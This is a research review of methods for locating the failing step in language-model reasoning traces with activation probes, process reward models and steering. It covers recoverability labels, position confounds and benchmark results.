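A probe that detects only a problem's difficulty can predict many wrong answers, but it can't locate the step where a solution went wrong, because the problem's difficulty is the same at every step. Locating that step is therefore a stricter test of whether activations carry information about individual steps. But failures tend to come late in a trace, so a probe can still score well by detecting how far along the solution is.

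In the most careful test so far, Subhnil and colleagues found that no single probe located failures more accurately than a rule based only on the length of the trace. Probes trained on labels for each step are better at picking out wrong steps, but the published tests don't rule out that they succeed by using position or the final answer.

### When a trace can no longer be rescued

Subhnil and colleagues had two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, attempt 35,854 hard mathematics problems, usually four times each. Whenever a trace ended in a wrong answer, they cut it before the first step, after each of the first two steps, and then after every second step. At each cut they estimated recoverability from 8 or sometimes 16 continuations.

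A low success rate at one cut doesn't prove that the trace is lost, because the model may get back on track later. They therefore use the best success rate from that point to the end of the trace:

$$V^*_t = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}, \qquad t_{\text{fail}} = \min\{\,t : V^*_t \le 0.1\,\}$$

The failure step, *t*_fail, is the first step from which the success rate never again rises above 0.1. Here is how this works on the egg problem (3 boxes of 12 eggs, 6 break), with invented counts:

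| Text so far ends with | Does this step follow from the problem and earlier steps? | Right answers in 8 continuations | Best success rate from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | – | 8 | 1.00 |
| 1. 3 × 12 = 38 | no | 5 | 0.625 |
| 2. 38 − 6 = 32 | yes | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3. The problem does say that 6 eggs break. | yes | 2 | 0.25 |
| 4. So 32 eggs are left. | yes | 0 | 0 |

The first invalid step is step 1, but the model still corrects the error in 5 of 8 continuations. The failure step is step 4, which follows validly from step 2. A perfect detector of invalid steps would therefore flag step 1 and be marked wrong. A trace can also become unrecoverable without any invalid step, for example if the model starts to list thousands of cases and never finishes.

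The zero at step 2 shows why the definition takes later steps into account. All eight attempts may have failed by chance, or because the model rarely rereads the problem as it did in step 3. Choosing the first step with the lowest success rate, as Setlur and colleagues did in 2024, would give step 2. In the real data, that rule picks the same step as the definition above in only 15% of the smaller model's traces and 13% of the larger one's.

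Which step counts as the failure step can depend on what the model writes next. If the model had written "So 32 eggs are left" straight after step 2, the failure step would have been step 2, although the text up to that point would be identical. A monitor that runs while the model is writing therefore can't always identify the failure step as soon as it appears. Subhnil and colleagues prove a general version of this, but they don't measure how often it matters.

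The definition divides wrong-answer traces into three types:

| Type | Recoverability | Share, 4B model | Share, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 0.1 or less at every cut, even before the first step | 56% | 53% |
| Derailed trace (a "PIT" in the paper) | above 0.1 at first, then lost for good | 39% | 38% |
| Near miss | above 0.1 up to the last cut | 5% | 9% |

Only derailed traces have a failure step within the reasoning. The labels measure recoverability and don't directly measure validity, since a continuation that reaches the right answer through a bad argument counts as a success. They also depend on the length limit. The original traces could run to about 16,000 tokens, but each continuation had to finish within 4,096, so a trace would count as unrecoverable if the model needed more tokens than that to start again.

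### Three kinds of training label

A probe can learn to find the failure step from final answers, the success rates of continuations, or known failure steps. Subhnil and colleagues tried all three with small transformers that read activations from layers 23 and 24 at each step.

The probe trained on final answers learned to estimate, at every step, the probability that the trace would reach the right answer. At the last step, it separated right-answer from wrong-answer traces with an AUROC of 0.81 in both models. A classifier that used eleven simple features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, reached 0.78 in one model and 0.77 in the other.

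This probe misclassified derailed traces, the ones beyond rescue, most often. In the 8B model, it gave 81% of them a probability of at least 0.5 of being right, compared with 47% of near misses. A model's activations may look much the same whether it has settled on a wrong answer or a right one. Another probe, trained mainly on the success rates, used the same layers but ranked the two types in the opposite order. A randomly chosen derailed trace scored higher than a near miss 76% of the time with the first probe and 40% of the time with the second. The probes differed in other ways too, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal, but the ranking clearly depends on the probe as well as the activations.

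If the answer-trained probe detected the failure as it happened, its estimate would drop at that step. In the 8B model, the estimate averaged 0.035 lower at the failure step than at the trace's other steps. The difference was only 0.005 when the comparison was limited to steps at a similar position in the same trace, so position accounts for most of the drop. In the 4B model, the difference from steps at similar positions was indistinguishable from zero.

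To test localisation, Subhnil and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it fell within two steps of the failure step. The baseline was a *length rule*, which always guesses the same fraction of the way through:

$$\hat{t} = \text{round}\big(f\,(L-1)\big)$$

*L* is the number of steps in the trace, and researchers choose *f* on other problems to get the most correct predictions. With *f* = 0.75, for example, the guess for a 21-step trace is step 15. These are the results:

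| Training label | Model | Traces tested | Probe correct | Length rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure step | 4B | 2,289 | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Failure step, tested on a second set of labels | 4B | 818 | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| Success rate of continuations | 4B | 205–242 per run | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Final answer | 4B | 205–242 per run | 30.4% | 48.1% |
| Success rate of continuations | 8B | 2,805–2,918 per run | 42.9% | 50.3% |

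The probe trained on failure steps had access to the whole trace and scored highest among the probes, but it scored below the length rule in all ten training runs. Training on success rates appeared better than training on final answers until both probes also received statistics on the model's next-token probabilities, when they scored 34.0% and 34.2%.

Despite these results, the activations may still contain information about the failure step. In each run, either the probe or the rule, but not both, located the failure step in about a third of the traces, so the probe wasn't just reproducing the rule. Averaging the predictions of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 5.0. With a different weighting of the training examples, the gain was 1.7 points and the interval included zero.

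Two faults in the data may have hidden a stronger signal. A coding error made the probes read activations up to 512 tokens too early, so in about half of the traces the reading for the last step came from an earlier step. Subhnil and colleagues did not repeat the tests with corrected positions. The second fault, which they consider more important, is that 4 to 16 continuations give only a rough estimate of recoverability. Two rounds of labelling put 84 of 815 shared traces in different categories.

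The target is also coarse. Each step has at least 400 tokens, so a window of five steps covers at least 2,000, and even a successful probe would leave a person with a lot to read. The length rule is a good control for position, but there is no comparable control for content, such as a classifier that predicts the failure step from the text alone.

### Labels for every step

Most work on checking steps uses *process reward models*, which are separate language models trained to score each step of a solution. They read the problem and the steps as text and have no access to the activations of the model that wrote the steps. Developers first built process reward models to guide training, and now also use their scores to choose among several attempts or possible next steps.

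Some process reward models learn from human judgements of steps, as in PRM800K, so their scores are closer to measuring validity. Others learn from whether sampled continuations succeed, so their scores estimate recoverability.

*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) describes the activation monitor mentioned at the start. The probe is a transformer with fewer than 10 million parameters, and the paper compares it with process reward models that have 1.5 to 8 billion. It takes the activations from all layers at every token, passes them through its own attention layers, and scores each step from the average over that step's tokens. Another version replaces the activations with the language model's attention weights and next-token scores.

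For training, Ni and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write three solutions to each of 10,800 problems from PRM800K. Either the larger model DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B itself then labelled every step, with access to the correct final answer. These labels are probably closest to gold-state validity, but access to the answer may also make the labelling model more likely to reject steps in a wrong solution. DeepSeek-R1's labels matched human labels 95% of the time for PRM800K and about 90% for other subjects.

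The tests measure how well a probe detects incorrect steps, using the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC). Precision is the share of flagged steps that are really incorrect, and recall is the share of incorrect steps that the probe flags. The area is the average precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing gives roughly the share of incorrect steps in the data, which varies greatly here, from about 6% on GSM8K to 59% on a task about planning meetings. These are averages for solutions by Qwen3-8B:

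| Method | Mathematics | Planning and general questions | All eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| Best process reward model overall | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| Probe, labels from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.488 | 0.639 | 0.582 |
| Probe, labels from Qwen3-8B | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |

The process reward model was slightly better than the probes on mathematics, its speciality, but the probes were better on the other subjects, even though they too were trained only on mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 also labelled the test data, which might have favoured a probe trained on its labels, but the probe trained on Qwen's labels did even better.

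The probe's advantage doesn't hold for every model. When Qwen3-32B reasoned in its long, free-form style, the best process reward model scored 0.613 overall and the probe 0.585. The gap was much wider on GSM8K, at 0.930 against 0.535. Ni and colleagues describe the probe as competitive with or stronger than process reward models in this setting, both on mathematics and on other subjects, but on mathematics the probe averaged 0.631 against 0.748.

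None of these scores distinguishes detecting incorrect steps from detecting wrong final answers. Suppose 10% of traces have a wrong answer, half the steps in those traces are incorrect, and all other steps are correct. Random guessing then gives a PR-AUC of 0.05. A probe that detected only wrong answers would give every step in the wrong-answer traces the same high score. Half of those steps are incorrect, so its PR-AUC would be about 0.5, close to the actual probe's 0.534 on MATH. Scoring steps separately within right-answer and wrong-answer traces, as in the paired-problem experiment, would show whether the probe also detects incorrect steps.

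The experiment also doesn't control for position or content. Ni and colleagues tested which tokens affected the probe most by replacing the features of one token at a time. The most important token was the last one in about 40% of steps, which fits the idea that a judgement about a step forms at its end. In about 2.5% of steps it was the word "Wait", a cue that any reader of the text could use. The probe is also powerful enough to do some of the checking itself. A linear probe trained on the same labels did worse, so the more powerful probe may succeed partly by combining information across tokens that the model never combines.

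Using the probe to guide the model as it writes a solution comes closer to a controlled comparison. In *beam search*, the model keeps five partial solutions, proposes five next steps for each, and keeps the five highest-scoring results. All the candidates are for the same problem and the same step number, so difficulty and position can't help much in choosing between them. Average accuracy over seven datasets was 76.6% with the probe using DeepSeek's labels, 71.6% with the better of two process reward models, and about 68% with a single attempt. The probe can evidently rank possible next steps, but accuracy here measures only final answers, so a probe that preferred the most promising steps over the valid ones would do just as well.

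### Position in the solution

A step's position is a serious confound because activations encode it strongly. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to solve GSM8K problems in numbered steps. They recorded the activation just before each "Step" label. For each step number, they trained a linear probe to distinguish it from the others.

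The probe for step 1 was more than 99% accurate at every layer, which is unsurprising because step 1 comes right after the prompt, while the other steps come after a line of reasoning. For step 5, accuracy was between 58% and 77% at the first layer and passed 90% only after layer 6. Sun, Dong and colleagues tested whether the model was only counting the step labels it had written, which it might do because it has to produce the next number. They applied the probes to solutions written without numbered steps, and the best layers still reached 84% or more for every step. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 59%.

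The same probes also identified position in harder mathematics and in exam questions from many subjects, with accuracies of at least 85%. However, the study doesn't compare the probes with a count of the tokens so far, so they may be detecting the amount of text rather than how far the reasoning has progressed.

The labels for correctness in this study describe only the final answer. Sun, Dong and colleagues measured how far the last layer's activation moved from one step to the next, and compared solutions with right and wrong answers:

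| Movement | Average distance, right answers | Average distance, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| Last step to answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 |

One paper concludes that right and wrong solutions follow similar paths through a model's activations at first and diverge late. The activations move equally far in the early steps, but this is weak evidence for similar paths because they could be moving in different directions. A classifier using the first two steps did predict whether the answer would be correct slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.63. The late divergence also doesn't show where the mistakes were, because most errors could happen late, or an early error could affect the activations only as the answer approaches.

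Features from the end of the solution predicted a wrong answer with an average AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.649 for the number of steps and 0.765 for features of the next-token scores. Balancing the solutions by length made little difference. In the appendix, the activation just before the answer marker had an average AUROC of 0.859 by itself and 0.853 when combined with the movement during the last step. This doesn't support Sun, Dong and colleagues' argument that correctness depends on the path and not just on where the model ends up.

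The position probes transferred to new material much better than the classifier for right answers. The classifier's AUROC was 0.87 on GSM8K but only 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.64 on exam questions. It fell to 0.60 on GSM8K solutions that the model wrote without formatting instructions, although the problems were of the same kind and about two thirds of the solutions still had numbered steps. The position probes still worked on these solutions. The classifier had apparently learned something tied to the original prompt. These results support the claim that position can be decoded separately, but they are much weaker evidence that correctness in general can be.

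### Steering back to a typical path

Sun, Dong and colleagues then tried to correct solutions while the model was writing them. For each step number, they averaged the activations from solutions that reached the right answer, which gave them an "ideal" path. When a new solution's activation at a step was too far from that step's average, they pushed it back towards the average.

Steering raised accuracy from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems that the model solved in six steps and from 67.7% to 75.4% on those solved in seven. The percentages fit groups of 171 and 65 problems, which would make the gains 13 and 5 problems. Steering made almost no difference on problems with five steps or fewer.

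It isn't clear that the intervention works through correctness. The average for step 4 contains whatever right solutions have in common at that step, and much of that is probably position. Pushing a solution that has strayed from this average back towards it may help by keeping the model at the usual pace or making its text more regular. Steering towards the average of wrong-answer solutions at the same step would help to distinguish these explanations. If accuracy rose just as much, correctness would explain little of the improvement.

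The causal evidence for position is better. Moving activations towards those that precede the answer marker shortened solutions, and moving them away lengthened solutions. At low strengths this changed accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, but at high strengths the model repeated itself in loops.

The classifier also determined when to intervene. It flagged 12.3% of GSM8K solutions, and 90 of these, a little over half, were wrong. Making the model write another step corrected 26 of the wrong solutions but made 14 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 0.9 points. Doing the same to every solution lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, and inserting a sentence beginning with "Wait" every time lowered it by 30.5. Knowing which solutions are likely to fail is therefore useful, but it doesn't identify the step to repair, and the model continues from the end of its working even if the error came earlier.

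### Steps checked against a unique solution

Judges and sampled continuations both produce noisy labels. *A Modular Dataset to Demonstrate LLM Abstraction Capability* (Atanas and Liu, 2025) avoids this noise by using puzzles in which clues determine where two people sit and what colours they wear. Llama 3.1 8B solved 67.6% of 10,000 such puzzles. Three worked examples in the prompt led it to use standard phrases such as "Alice is not sitting on the right", which a program could extract and compare with the true arrangement.

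These labels measure gold-state validity, so an error carried over from an earlier step counts as incorrect. Each puzzle has only one solution, so a true statement always follows from the full set of clues. But it counts as correct even if it doesn't follow from the reasoning the model has given, as with a lucky guess.

A small neural network predicted the label of each statement from the activations at the statement's last five tokens. Its accuracy was above 80% at most layers and highest in the middle and late ones. Atanas and Liu made sure that no test puzzle was a training puzzle with the names, colours or order of clues changed, which is a good control for memorised content.

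The accuracy is hard to interpret, however, because the study doesn't report how many statements were true. Suppose solutions with right answers contained only true statements, and half the statements in the others were true. If all solutions were equally long, 67.6% + 16.2% = 83.8% of the statements would be true, and a classifier that always answered "true" would do as well as the trained one. The study also doesn't compare true and false statements separately within right-answer and wrong-answer solutions, or at the same position in a solution.

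In a second experiment, Atanas and Liu tested whether activations depend more on a line's wording or on its logical role. They had the model read correct solutions written by a program and compared its activations for two kinds of pairs. Some pairs were identical lines from logically different puzzles, and others were corresponding lines from puzzles that differed only in details such as names and colours. In layers 10 to 20, activations were more similar for the corresponding lines than for the identical ones.

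They interpret this as a representation of abstract logic, but the lines' positions could produce the same pattern. Corresponding lines occupy the same place in their solutions, while the identical lines were chosen from different places in the logical sequence. Llama 3.1 8B encodes the step number so strongly that lines at the same place should have similar activations even if the model represented nothing about their logic.

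The puzzle generator could remove this confound by pairing puzzles like the arithmetic and logic problems, with the same sentence at the same point in both solutions. The puzzles would add an exact check on statements that a model writes itself.
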